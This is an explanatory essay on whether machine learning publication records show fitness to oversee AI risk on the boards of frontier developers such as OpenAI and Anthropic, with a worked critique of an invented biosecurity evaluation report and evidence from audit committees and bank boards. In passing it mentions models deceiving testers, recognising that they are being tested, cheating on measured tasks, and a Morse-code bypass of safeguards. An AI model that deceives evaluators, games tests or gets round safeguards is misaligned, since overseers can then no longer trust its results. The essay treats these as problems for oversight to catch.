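# Machine learning research records as evidence of competence to oversee AI risk

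## What directors of an AI developer have to judge

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its board of directors supervises its executives, and part of that work is overseeing the risks its models pose. A model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, or could act against the wishes of the people who run it. One qualification that the people choosing directors can check fairly easily is a research record, which consists of a person's machine learning publications, citations, posts held and systems built. (Machine learning is the branch of computer science behind today's AI, in which programs learn from data.) How much this record shows about a person's fitness for the board depends on what directors have to do.

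Suppose a board committee meets on a Thursday to decide whether to release a new model. The company's safety staff report that the model passed its tests: it gave no useful help with building a biological weapon, and the testers did not catch it deceiving them. The executives want to launch on Monday, and they expect a rival to launch within the month. The committee can approve the release, delay it until the staff have done more work, or refuse it.

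OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee faces decisions of this kind. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that the committee can halt a release it finds unsafe. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, described a slightly weaker power to him, the ability to request delays until the company has put certain safeguards in place. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever used this power, because its proceedings are confidential.

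### Fluency, judgment and independence

Oversight competence is what a director needs to supervise how a developer handles risk. It consists of technical fluency, risk judgment, and the independence to use both.

Technical fluency is the ability to follow, question and check technical claims about AI systems without relying on the person who makes them. If staff report that a model "passed" a test for a dangerous ability, a fluent director would ask whether the testers tried hard to draw that ability out, with better tools and many attempts, or only asked a few times. The director would also ask whether they tested the version that will go on sale or an earlier one, whether the model could tell that it was in a test, and whether the pass mark was fixed before the results came in. A director who cannot think of these questions, or cannot follow the answers, has to take the staff's word that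 the model passed.

Risk judgment is the ability to estimate how likely and how bad an outcome is, and to act sensibly on the estimate. Some invented numbers show how it differs from fluency. Say the committee thought, before the tests, that there was a 10% chance that the model had a dangerous ability. Say also that the tests detect such an ability 80% of the time where it exists, and clear a harmless model 95% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a model which passed is dangerous all the same:

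(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

If the tests detect 80% of dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. If they detect only half, the chance is about 5.5%. Judging which detection rate is closer to the truth mostly takes technical fluency, while setting the initial 10% estimate and making the final decision take risk judgment. Suppose a month of further work would halve the remaining danger. With the better tests, the delay is worthwhile if the harm would be at least 88 times as bad as the delay. With the worse tests, the threshold is 36 times. Nobody on the committee will have figures this exact, but anyone who votes to release or to wait is taking a view on all of them.

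A single estimate of this sort is almost impossible to judge right or wrong afterwards, because a model that had a 5% chance of causing a disaster will usually not cause one. With many estimates, it is possible to check a person's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them will happen.

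Kolter's recollection gives some reason to doubt that technical fluency brings risk judgment with it. He told O'Brien that very few people, even among those working deeply in machine learning, had anticipated the present explosion of capabilities and risks. This is one researcher's impression, not a measurement, but he has good reason to think well of his field.

Directors' independence matters because the company bears most of the burden of a delay, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who have no dealings with the company. Anthropic gave this as the reason for its unusual corporate structure when it was set up, explaining that customers and suppliers can negotiate terms that reflect how a company's conduct affects them, but the general public cannot. A director who owns shares in the developer, or owes a job to its chief executive, has a reason to give more weight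 to the delay and less to the harm, and may do so without noticing.

The first version of OpenAI's committee had strong technical expertise but little independence. When the board formed it in May 2024, its members were chief executive Sam Altman, three outside directors and five of the company's own experts, including the chief scientist and the heads of security, safety systems and alignment science (research into making AI systems behave as people intend) (OpenAI, 2024). Few groups could have matched those five on the technical questions. But they were reviewing their own or their colleagues' work alongside their chief executive, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 Altman left, and Fortune (2024) reported that a new committee of independent directors would supervise safety evaluations and could delay a launch until the company had dealt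 with safety concerns.

### Why selectors look at research records

The people who choose directors have to find all three qualities in a stranger, usually within a few months. A research record is attractive because anyone can look it up in an afternoon, and because it takes years to build, which makes it hard to fake quickly. Other researchers have also already assessed the work. Reviewers accepted or rejected the papers, later researchers cited or ignored them, and universities and laboratories competed to hire the people who wrote them. A selector who can't judge any of the papers can still rely on these assessments.

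There is no equivalent of a research record for judgment about risk. Hardly anyone writes down probabilities for years and lets others score them, and a good decision to wait may leave no evidence that it prevented a disaster. People choosing directors can partly check a candidate's independence by asking about shares and past employers, but friendships and hopes for a future job are harder to detect.

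The research record is a proxy, an easily observed stand-in for a quality that is hard to observe. Relying on it can let through people who are unfit, such as an engineer who can check a technical report line by line but has always assumed that problems get fixed after launch, or who stands to gain from the launch. It can also exclude people who are fit. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY, was joining its board and the company's board. Vince was once chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs, and the announcement mentions no machine learning research. Whether he judges AI risk well is not yet known, but a selector who insisted on publications would have ruled him out without assessing his judgment.

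Selectors can learn more easily from appointing an unfit director than from passing over a fit person. Colleagues can notice an unfit director's poor decisions, but nobody finds out what the person passed over would have decided. Selectors who go by experience will therefore tend to correct only the first kind of error.

If selectors demand more papers or more citations, they will turn away more fit people. They will also let through fewer unfit ones, provided that people with more papers are more likely to have the qualities the unfit lack. That is plausible for technical fluency but much less clear for judgment. People with more papers could even be less independent, since a long career at the front of the field often means a long association with the companies in it.

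### Who holds the posts now

Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2024 Fortune listed three other members: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had commanded the military's Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee still had four members in November 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, in September 2026. Assuming that none of the earlier four has left, the committee has five members as of December 2026, two of whom come from AI research.

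Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a five-seat body of outsiders. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a public sale of shares, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees also advise on risk, but Anthropic expected from the outset that the board would make the important decisions. A trustee's main task is therefore to judge the people who will judge models. This arguably takes less technical fluency than a seat on OpenAI's committee, but a trustee still needs enough to recognize it in others.

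The Trust has four members, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organization. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard, joined in October. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it explained that the trustees hold no equity in the company and take no share of its profits. It pays them only for their time.

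The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He had been a trustee since January, according to Anthropic. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but a rule against owning shares does not cover every tie a trustee might have or later form.

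Stubbs has a very distinguished research record, but a selector who counted only machine learning papers would have turned him down. He belonged to one of the teams that found the expansion of the universe to be accelerating. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, cited his research career as evidence of judgment and independence, praising him to Kahn for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". He knows AI from using it daily in his own work and from advising on it at Harvard. *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that he was senior adviser on generative AI to the Faculty of Arts and Sciences until a few weeks before his appointment.

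The Trust currently has no one who has made a career of AI safety research. The registration statement puts AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano was one of the original five trustees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He added that the founders and the employees together can overrule the Trust, so even a well-chosen trustee's decisions may not be final.

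The board itself has seven seats. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer, sets out who fills them. Holders of common stock elected Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive. Investors elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The Trust elected the other directors:

- Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix
- Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and White House deputy chief of staff
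- Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis

The Trust's fourth seat fell vacant in May 2026, when the software executive Jay Kreps resigned, and public reports since then name no successor.

None of the outside directors made a career in machine learning research. Dario Amodei did, but he runs the company that the board supervises, so his expertise cannot substitute for an independent director's. Anthropic's stated reasons for choosing its directors mostly concern judgment. It emphasized Liddell's record of helping organizations get technology and governance right when the stakes are high, and pointed out that Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Narasimhan's experience is closer to the Thursday meeting than it may look, since a drug company also has to decide, from imperfect trials, whether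 a product is safe enough to sell.

This evidence shows whom the companies chose and which reasons they were willing to publish, but not how well any of these people make decisions. There is little direct evidence of that because the proceedings are confidential. Better evidence comes from studies of experts' forecasts and of specialist directors in other industries, though it applies to AI companies only by analogy.

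Some people want more machine learning researchers on these boards because they think directors who cannot critically examine a test report will approve whatever the executives propose. Others prefer directors with experience in government, medicine or finance. They argue that a board can hire technical advisers, and that it is harder to find someone who has made grave decisions on incomplete evidence and is willing to refuse a chief executive.

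## Reading a research and engineering record for technical fluency

The case for putting machine learning researchers on these boards starts with the fact that executives know much more than directors do. The company's staff built the model, chose the tests, ran them and wrote the report. Outside directors may see the report only a few days before they vote, and most of the people who could explain it to them work for the chief executive.

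A board's lack of technical fluency may do little harm while the staff agree. But suppose that, shortly before a release meeting, two engineers tell the committee that the tests were too weak to show anything, and the head of safety replies that they have misunderstood the tests. Directors who can follow the dispute can ask both sides for evidence and judge whose account holds up. Otherwise, they have to decide whom to believe based on things like rank, manner and past reliability. These are reasonable things to consider, but they mostly favor the executives, who are senior to the engineers and have sat in meetings with the directors for years. So a board without technical fluency will tend to side with management in disputes where someone should be checking on management.

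A director's technical fluency probably helps even when there is no dispute. Staff who expect the director to ask how many attempts the model had at each task will record the number, and may run more attempts beforehand to avoid embarrassment.

This argument is based on incentives. There seem to be no studies of whether AI company directors with research records ask better questions, and the nearest evidence is about specialist directors in other industries.

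### A safety report and the questions it raises

Here is an invented summary of the kind a committee might receive before a vote:

- The model answered 12 of 40 questions about solving problems in a virology laboratory correctly (30%). Human virologists average 40%.
- The testers set it 20 longer tasks in planning the production of a dangerous virus, with one attempt at each. It completed none.
- It refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a biological weapon.
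- Conclusion: the model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to build such a weapon.

Every number could be accurate and the conclusion could still be wrong. Forty questions is a small sample, for a start. The usual 95% margin of error on the first result is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40) ≈ 0.14

which means that the model's true success rate on questions of this kind could plausibly lie anywhere from 16% to 44%. That range includes the virologists' 40%. If the model had scored 30% on 400 questions, the margin would be about 4.5 points and it would clearly be below them. The 20 failures are also weaker evidence than they look. A model that could complete 14% of such tasks would still fail 20 in a row about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

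A fluent director would then ask how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out, which specialists call elicitation. If a model completes a task in 5% of its attempts, one attempt has a 5% chance of revealing the ability, and 50 attempts have a 92% chance. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) separates average performance from the best an AI agent can do with enough resources, and recommends that people step in when something irrelevant, such as a broken website, stops the agent. Thorough elicitation takes a lot of work, so testers in a hurry are likely to do too little of it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post from June 2025, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all underestimating their models for this reason, and that outsiders could not tell by how much. How many attempts to allow is debatable,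 because 50 attempts help an attacker only if he can tell which of them worked, and a novice often can't. A director has to be able to follow that debate to know whether one attempt per task was reasonable.

It also matters which model took the tests. The staff may have tested an earlier version and trained the model further since. Or they may have tested a version with its safeguards on, so that refusals counted as wrong answers. Suppose the model refused 10 of the 40 virology questions and got 12 of the other 30 right. That is 40% of the questions it attempted, the same as the virologists' score, and anyone who got around the safeguards could use that model. A good report therefore needs results from at least two versions, one without safeguards to show what the model can do and the one for sale to show what it will do for a customer. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models,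 evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual safeguards.

The director would also ask whether the test questions, or their answers, were in the training data. On a test of dangerous ability, a leak raises the score and makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so a leak wouldn't explain a low score like 30%. It could explain the 98 refusals, because if those 100 requests or close copies of them were in the training data, the model may have learned to refuse them and few others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after its release.

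Training can also make the results of a knowledge test falsely reassuring. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that researchers designed WMDP, a set of questions about weapons, partly to help models "unlearn" hazardous information. A model that has unlearned the answers to those questions may score badly on them and still know a good deal of other hazardous information.

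Real reports have raised similar problems. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three company reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. OpenAI's report on its o3 model said that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test. This made o3 seem no more dangerous than o1, but the test was multiple-choice with one right answer per question, which may have been too easy to tell the two apart. The test's makers later ran both models on a harder format, in which a model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. They recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published, so the company did not ignore a known standard. Still, a technically fluent director could have asked at the time why a stronger model showed no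 gain.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is not exact, because the humans took a harder version of one test. Even so, a board told that a model is as good as an expert would have a quite different discussion from one told only that it is better than the last model.

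Directors don't have to think of all these questions themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. It covers the exact version tested, the elicitation methods, the number of questions, the uncertainty in the scores, the human comparison and the results that would rule a danger in or out. Anyone can read the checklist aloud at a meeting, but fluency is more useful for judging the answers. If the head of safety replies that the testers used "standard prompting with ten samples per item", somebody on the committee has to know whether that is a serious effort.

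Some of this knowledge is not specific to machine learning. Stubbs, the astrophysicist on Anthropic's Trust, would see at once that 40 questions are too few. Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, would surely ask whether the tested product is the one for sale. The questions about elicitation and training data are harder for someone who has never worked with these models, so they are the best reason for a selector to look at machine learning records.

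### What each part of a record shows

Suppose one candidate is a professor with 140 papers and 30,000 citations, and another is an engineer with three papers who spent four years at a frontier AI developer helping to train its language models. A selector who counts papers will put the professor far ahead. Fortnow (2026) repeats a saying about this habit, "Deans can't read but they can count," in *How Will We Judge?*, a blog post about academic hiring.

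The first thing to check in a publication record is the order of the authors' names. In most of machine learning, the first author did the largest share of the work and the last author leads the group. Suppose a professor is first author of nine papers, the latest from 2015, and last author of most of the others. The nine papers are good evidence that she could once design and run experiments herself. Her last-author papers show that she can pick promising problems and people, which is useful in a director, but she may not have looked closely at raw results for years. Theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. The long author lists on companies' model reports are little more informative, because a person listed there may have designed the training or only helped for a week.

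Many papers now include a statement of who had the idea, wrote the code and ran the experiments. This is better evidence than the order of names, but the authors write it themselves and have to keep working together, so it may overstate what some of them did. A selector can check by separately asking a co-author which part of the work would have failed without the candidate.

A long publication list usually means that the author did a small share of the work on each paper. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, allows each author up to 25 submissions a year, according to its *2027 Author Guidelines*. Someone who reached that limit and did nothing else all year would have about two weeks for each paper. Citation counts don't correct for this, because every author of a paper gets the same credit. A popular dataset can also collect more citations than a difficult experiment.

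It is better to read a few papers closely than to count them. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, describes a common practice in Europe where applicants attach three papers of their choice, and the committee judges those and largely ignores the length of the publication list. People choosing a director could do the same and pay a specialist to read the papers with them. This only works if someone reads the papers. When Fortnow was a department chair, he asked each applicant for a single paper, and he is not sure it was always read.

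The age of the work matters more in this field than in most. The professor's nine papers are older than today's language models. They are still evidence of lasting habits, such as suspicion of a result that looks too good, but not evidence that she knows what current models can do or how they exploit flaws in tests.

A recent publication date doesn't show that a candidate has worked with current models either, because academics often study old ones. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched for papers published since 2022 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They scored the models in 12,668 of these papers on an index of general capability. The median paper used models 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of the test. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and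 the gap was growing by about four points a year. Its exact size is uncertain, because most papers don't state when the tests took place and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 scored papers that do give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Their audit also covered applied work, not research on how to build models. A selector can still look up which models a candidate's latest papers used and ask what the candidate has worked with since.

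The engineer's four years of training large models are strong evidence of technical fluency that the professor may lack. People who do this work see how a small change late in training can alter a model's behavior, how test questions slip into the training data, and how much a score depends on the test settings. Few people outside the companies can learn this at full scale, because it costs too much. But "helped to train" covers many jobs, and the engineer may have spent all four years making the chips run faster without ever reading a safety test. A selector should ask what went wrong in a training run, how the engineer noticed, and what the team did next. Someone who was close to the work can usually answer in detail. The engineer may also have received shares in the company during those years, which would raise a separate question about independence.

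Much of the engineer's best work may be unpublished, because frontier AI developers keep many of their methods secret. An engineer with three papers could have had an outstanding career or a mediocre one, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from saying which projects succeeded. The selector then has to rely on references. Fortnow warns that letter writers in computer science tend to be as positive as they can without lying, so the reader has to infer the truth, and that many letters now seem to be AI-generated. Calling two former colleagues and asking both the same specific questions would probably be more useful than reading letters.

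Selectors who trust only what they can look up will tend to favor academics. That may help with independence, but they will miss some of the people who know current models best.

### When AI writes the papers and the code

A strong paper used to be good evidence that at least one of its authors understood the subject, because it was hard to write one without that understanding. AI has made this much easier. Because of this, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has new rules for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says people can now generate papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone studies it.

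Submissions have grown accordingly. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and now lists 1,665, even though each author may appear on no more than five. According to the same document, ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, went from 12,000 submissions for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. AI is probably not the only cause, but the amount of research could hardly have tripled in a year without it.

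AI tools have made a good paper much weaker evidence that its author understands the topic. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a selector thinks there is a 50% chance that a candidate understands a topic, then finds a strong paper on it by the candidate. Before AI tools, perhaps 60% of people who understood the topic and tried to write such a paper would have succeeded, compared with 3% of those who didn't understand it. By Bayes' rule, the paper would raise the chance that the candidate understands the topic from 50% to 95%. With AI tools, the success rates might be 90% and 45%, and a paper that is just as good or better would raise the chance only to 67%.

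Engineering records have the same weakness. *How the EECS Faculty Job Will Change* (2026), a blog post, points out that tools such as Codex and Claude Code let researchers produce results without writing a line of code. A public archive of a candidate's software used to show that the candidate could program, but now it may show only that the candidate can direct these tools, which is a different skill.

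In response, STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a talk of 20 to 30 minutes for every submission, in which a visible human author explains the problem, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The conference treats the rule as an experiment. It won't announce its decisions until February 2027, so nobody yet knows how well the videos separate authors who understand their papers from those who don't. One weakness is that an author can rehearse a recorded talk from an AI-written script, and no one can interrupt with a question.

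Fortnow endorses a remedy closer to what a board would need, a set of guidelines by a group of theory faculty. The faculty want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any number of earlier ones. They also want departments to test candidates' understanding of these works more thoroughly, for instance with a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard and takes questions. In the invented example, suppose that 80% of people who understand a topic do well under such questioning, as do 10% of those who don't. If a candidate does well, the probability that they understand the topic rises from 67% to 94%, nearly as high as it used to be on the strength of the paper alone.

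The cutoff in July 2026 makes it harder to choose directors by their papers. Papers from before AI could write them are the best evidence of their authors' understanding, but they cover older models. The newest papers cover the right models but are the weakest evidence that a candidate understands them. Even a careful reading of the record can't solve this problem, so the selector has to talk to the candidate.

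Selectors could hand the candidate a safety report like the one above and ask what is missing. A specialist with no ties to the company could listen for the important points, such as whether refusals counted as wrong answers, and then change a detail to see if the candidate's view changes sensibly. This tests technical fluency more directly than any publication does, and a candidate with no papers can take it too. Some eminent people would refuse to be examined, and selectors who are not fluent themselves would have to trust the examiner, but an hour of this would probably help them judge a candidate's fluency better than another hundred citations would.

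### Advisers and study as substitutes

Many lawyers would say that a board can do without technically fluent directors because it can get the knowledge from others. In *Board Oversight of AI*, an April 2026 post on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, Gesser, Juergens and Regner write that directors can take regular briefings from the chief technology officer and hire technical consultants. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. The three lawyers add that few people have both deep AI expertise and the other qualities of a good director. They also warn that such experts may have conflicts of interest, such as investments in AI companies, and that the other directors may defer to them too much.

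This seems right for most companies. A supermarket chain that uses AI to plan deliveries does not need a machine learning researcher on its board. But Gesser and colleagues make an exception for the very small share of companies that need an expert because AI is so fundamental to them. A company whose product is the most capable AI in the world seems as clear a case as any.

The legal protection also concerns whether shareholders can hold a director liable after a decision goes badly, which is not the committee's question. It may shield a director who relied in good faith on a weak test report, but it doesn't make the model safer.

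A board that relies on advisers still faces the original problem. Advisers chosen by management may depend on it for their next contract. If the board chooses them but has no technically fluent member, it will have much the same trouble choosing an adviser as deciding which engineer to believe. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model, so published reports give little help with the choice.

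Even very good advisers depend somewhat on the company. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. A board could insist on seeing the unedited findings, so this need not weaken the advice it gets. Outside testers also can't observe everything themselves, which is a harder problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a list of questions METR sent OpenAI about an earlier model, GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, but that added confidence depended on OpenAI answering accurately.

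Advisers also don't always deliver a figure that a director can accept as it stands. METR's measurement of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR treated the cases in which the model had cheated. Someone on the committee has to decide how to interpret such a result. With advisers, a board can probably manage with only one or two technically fluent directors, but a board with none would have trouble using their advice.

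The other objection is that a capable outsider can become fluent. When Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, a commenter in an online discussion suggested that directors without a technical background could read papers and perhaps learn to train language models. The commenter's impression, which he called naive, was that AI is a shallow enough field that a person could gain most of the necessary expertise within a year by spending 15 hours a week on it.

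That could be right, because answering the questions about the invented report takes some statistics and a good idea of how people train and test models, but no advanced mathematics. A retired general who ran Cyber Command is also used to judging technical claims he could not have produced himself. Someone like Stubbs, who knows how to measure things and uses AI every day, might need much less than a year. There is no evidence on how long it takes in practice, and a director who has only read about elicitation may still miss things that someone who has done it would notice.

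Time is the more obvious obstacle. Fifteen hours a week for a year is 780 hours. Another commenter replied that OpenAI's tax filings up to about 2022 listed outside directors as working at most about three hours a week, and doubted that they had worked even that much. If directors spent all three hours on study and none on board business, the course would take five years, and much of what they learned in the first year would be out of date by the end. Nakasone had also just become the founding director of an institute at Vanderbilt University and a trustee of another university. A board that meant to rely on self-study would have to require directors to put in the hours and pay them for the time, and it would lose many of the busy people boards usually appoint.

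## What happened when other industries appointed specialist directors

Accounting, banking and aviation have all debated whether boards need specialist directors, usually after a disaster. Their experience is only an analogy for AI developers, and nearly all of the statistical evidence is correlational.

### Financial experts on audit committees

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 407 requires a company to disclose whether its audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts and auditors, includes a financial expert. If it does, the company must name the expert and state whether the expert is independent of management. If it doesn't, the company must explain why, but it does not have to appoint one.

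The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had to decide who counts as an expert. Its first draft favored people who had done the work themselves. An expert would have needed direct experience of preparing or auditing financial statements that raised similar issues to the company's own. Most of those who commented on this definition thought it too narrow, and the SEC (2003) widened it. Under the final rule, an "audit committee financial expert" must have:

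- an understanding of accounting principles and financial statements
- the ability to assess how those principles apply to estimates, accruals and reserves, which are the parts of the accounts that depend most on judgment
- experience of preparing, auditing, analyzing or evaluating statements of comparable complexity, or of actively supervising people who do
- an understanding of the company's internal controls over its financial reporting
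- an understanding of what an audit committee does

One person has to have all five attributes, so a committee can't qualify by pooling its members' knowledge. The expert can have acquired them by working as an accountant or finance chief, by supervising or assessing such people, or through "other relevant experience", but the SEC did not think education alone should be enough.

Some of the SEC's reasons apply to AI developers too. Insurers and oil companies have unusual accounts, and the SEC worried that few people without ties to a competitor would have experience with them, so it dropped the demand for closely matching experience. The problem is worse for AI developers, because nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model has worked for one of a handful of rivals. The SEC also removed a list of factors for boards to weigh, such as degrees, certificates and years in a post, after commenters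 warned that boards would apply it mechanically. And it specified that naming an expert does not reduce the duties of the other committee members, who might otherwise leave the accounts to the expert.

Companies complied quickly. Governance Intelligence (2005) reported that 91% of the boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, named at least one financial expert in 2004, up from 21% in 2003. The number of named experts rose from 146 to 832. Many companies were presumably naming people they already had, since the disclosure rule only began to apply during 2003 and boards can't have recruited almost 700 new experts in a year. Even among the experts who were new to an audit committee, slightly more than half already sat on the company's board. Companies can easily meet a broad definition of expertise by relabeling directors they already have.

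DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, tested whether investors placed more value on the narrower kind of expert, those with expertise in accounting. They studied 702 outside directors appointed to audit committees before the Act, and measured how far each company's share price moved over the three days around the announcement, adjusted for overall market movements. Prices rose on average when the new member was an accounting expert, but did not react to members with other financial expertise, such as experience of running a company. An earlier study, *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, found a similar rise for financial experts in 136 announcements from 1990 to 2001. Those companies were mostly small and had chosen to make the announcement, so they may have publicized only the appointments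 they expected investors to like.

This may apply to AI too, because audit committees and safety committees both check reports that management has prepared. If investors valued only the people who knew accounts well, a safety committee may benefit most from someone who knows safety tests well, and a general record in machine learning may be less useful. DeFond and colleagues also found that the rise in share price was concentrated in companies with strong governance. They concluded that expertise helps only when both the expert and the company can use it. OpenAI's first safety committee had plenty of experts, but they worked for the chief executive and could only make recommendations.

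The analogy with accountants has limits. They can compare a company's books with agreed principles, and the law requires an outside auditor to do so first. AI tests have no such agreed principles, for instance on how many attempts a model should get at each task. A share price also reflects only what investors expect to gain or lose themselves, so it might well fall if a new director were likely to make a developer hold back a dangerous model.

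### Bankers on bank boards

Investors' reactions to an appointment are predictions. Several groups of economists have compared how banks with different kinds of directors actually fared in the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, studied 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. German supervisory boards oversee a company's managers and are separate from them. The study gave each member up to three points for education, six for finance experience and five for management experience. The finance questions included whether the person had worked in banking or financial markets, and whether they had any of that experience after 1990, according to their article on the economics site VoxEU. Banks whose boards had lower average scores for finance experience lost more in the crisis.

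According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the boards of private banks scored about three times as high on financial competence as those of state-owned banks, where many members were political appointees who had never worked in banking. The state-owned banks' average losses were about three times those of the private banks. But state-owned banks differ from private ones in many other ways, including what politicians want from them, and with only 29 banks, it is hard to tell how much of the losses the boards caused.

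Hau, Radach and Thum wrote in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024) that research in many other countries had confirmed the link between competent boards and better performance. They also found that German bank boards had become only slightly more competent, despite legislation meant to improve them.

American evidence at first seemed to support this. Fernandes and Fich (2009), in *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?*, examined 398 US banks. Banks whose outside directors had more financial experience had better share performance in the crisis, were less likely to fail, and received less bailout money.

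*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) also studied US banks and found nearly the opposite. Its measure, according to a 2011 summary by Minton and colleagues, was the percentage of financial experts among a bank's independent directors. Banks with a higher percentage took more risk before the crisis, judged by either their balance sheets or the behavior of their shares. They did slightly better than other banks in good times and clearly worse in the crisis. In a 2010 version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, the damage to share prices was greater at larger banks.

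Two teams looked at the same country in the same crisis and came to different conclusions about experts. They used different samples and measures, which may explain most of the difference. Where the experts gained their experience may also matter. In a later paper, *Are outside directors with greater board tenure valuable?* (2023), Fernandes and Fich found that financial experience was more useful when directors had gained it through long service on their own bank's board than when they had gained it elsewhere. They also reported that banks with more long-serving independent directors limited their risks before the crisis and were less likely to need a government bailout. If that is right, new directors with impressive careers in finance were not the ones who helped most.

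It is also possible that only the first few experts on a board help. Many of the German state-owned banks had almost nobody on their boards who knew banking, so Hau and Thum may have measured the effect of having no expertise at all. John Almandoz and András Tilcsik studied the other end of the range in more than 1,300 small US banks over 17 years. In uncertain times, banks were more likely to fail if banking experts made up a larger share of the board. Even so, according to IESE Insight, the magazine of Almandoz's business school, a bank should probably have at least a couple of senior bankers on its board.

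One study fits this explanation badly. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) examined 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. These small regional banks presumably had few financial experts on their boards to begin with, yet more expertise was associated with more risk and no better performance. Froneberg and his colleagues suspected that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

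All of these results could mislead in the same way, because banks choose their directors. Suppose 50 banks trade in complicated securities and another 50 make ordinary loans. In a crisis, each trading bank loses 10% of its value and each lending bank loses 2%, whoever is on the board. The trading banks want directors who understand the securities, so 40 of them have boards with many experts, compared with 10 of the lending banks. The average loss is then 8.4% at the 50 banks with many experts and 3.6% at the other 50. Experts would appear to more than double a bank's losses, although in this example they have no effect.

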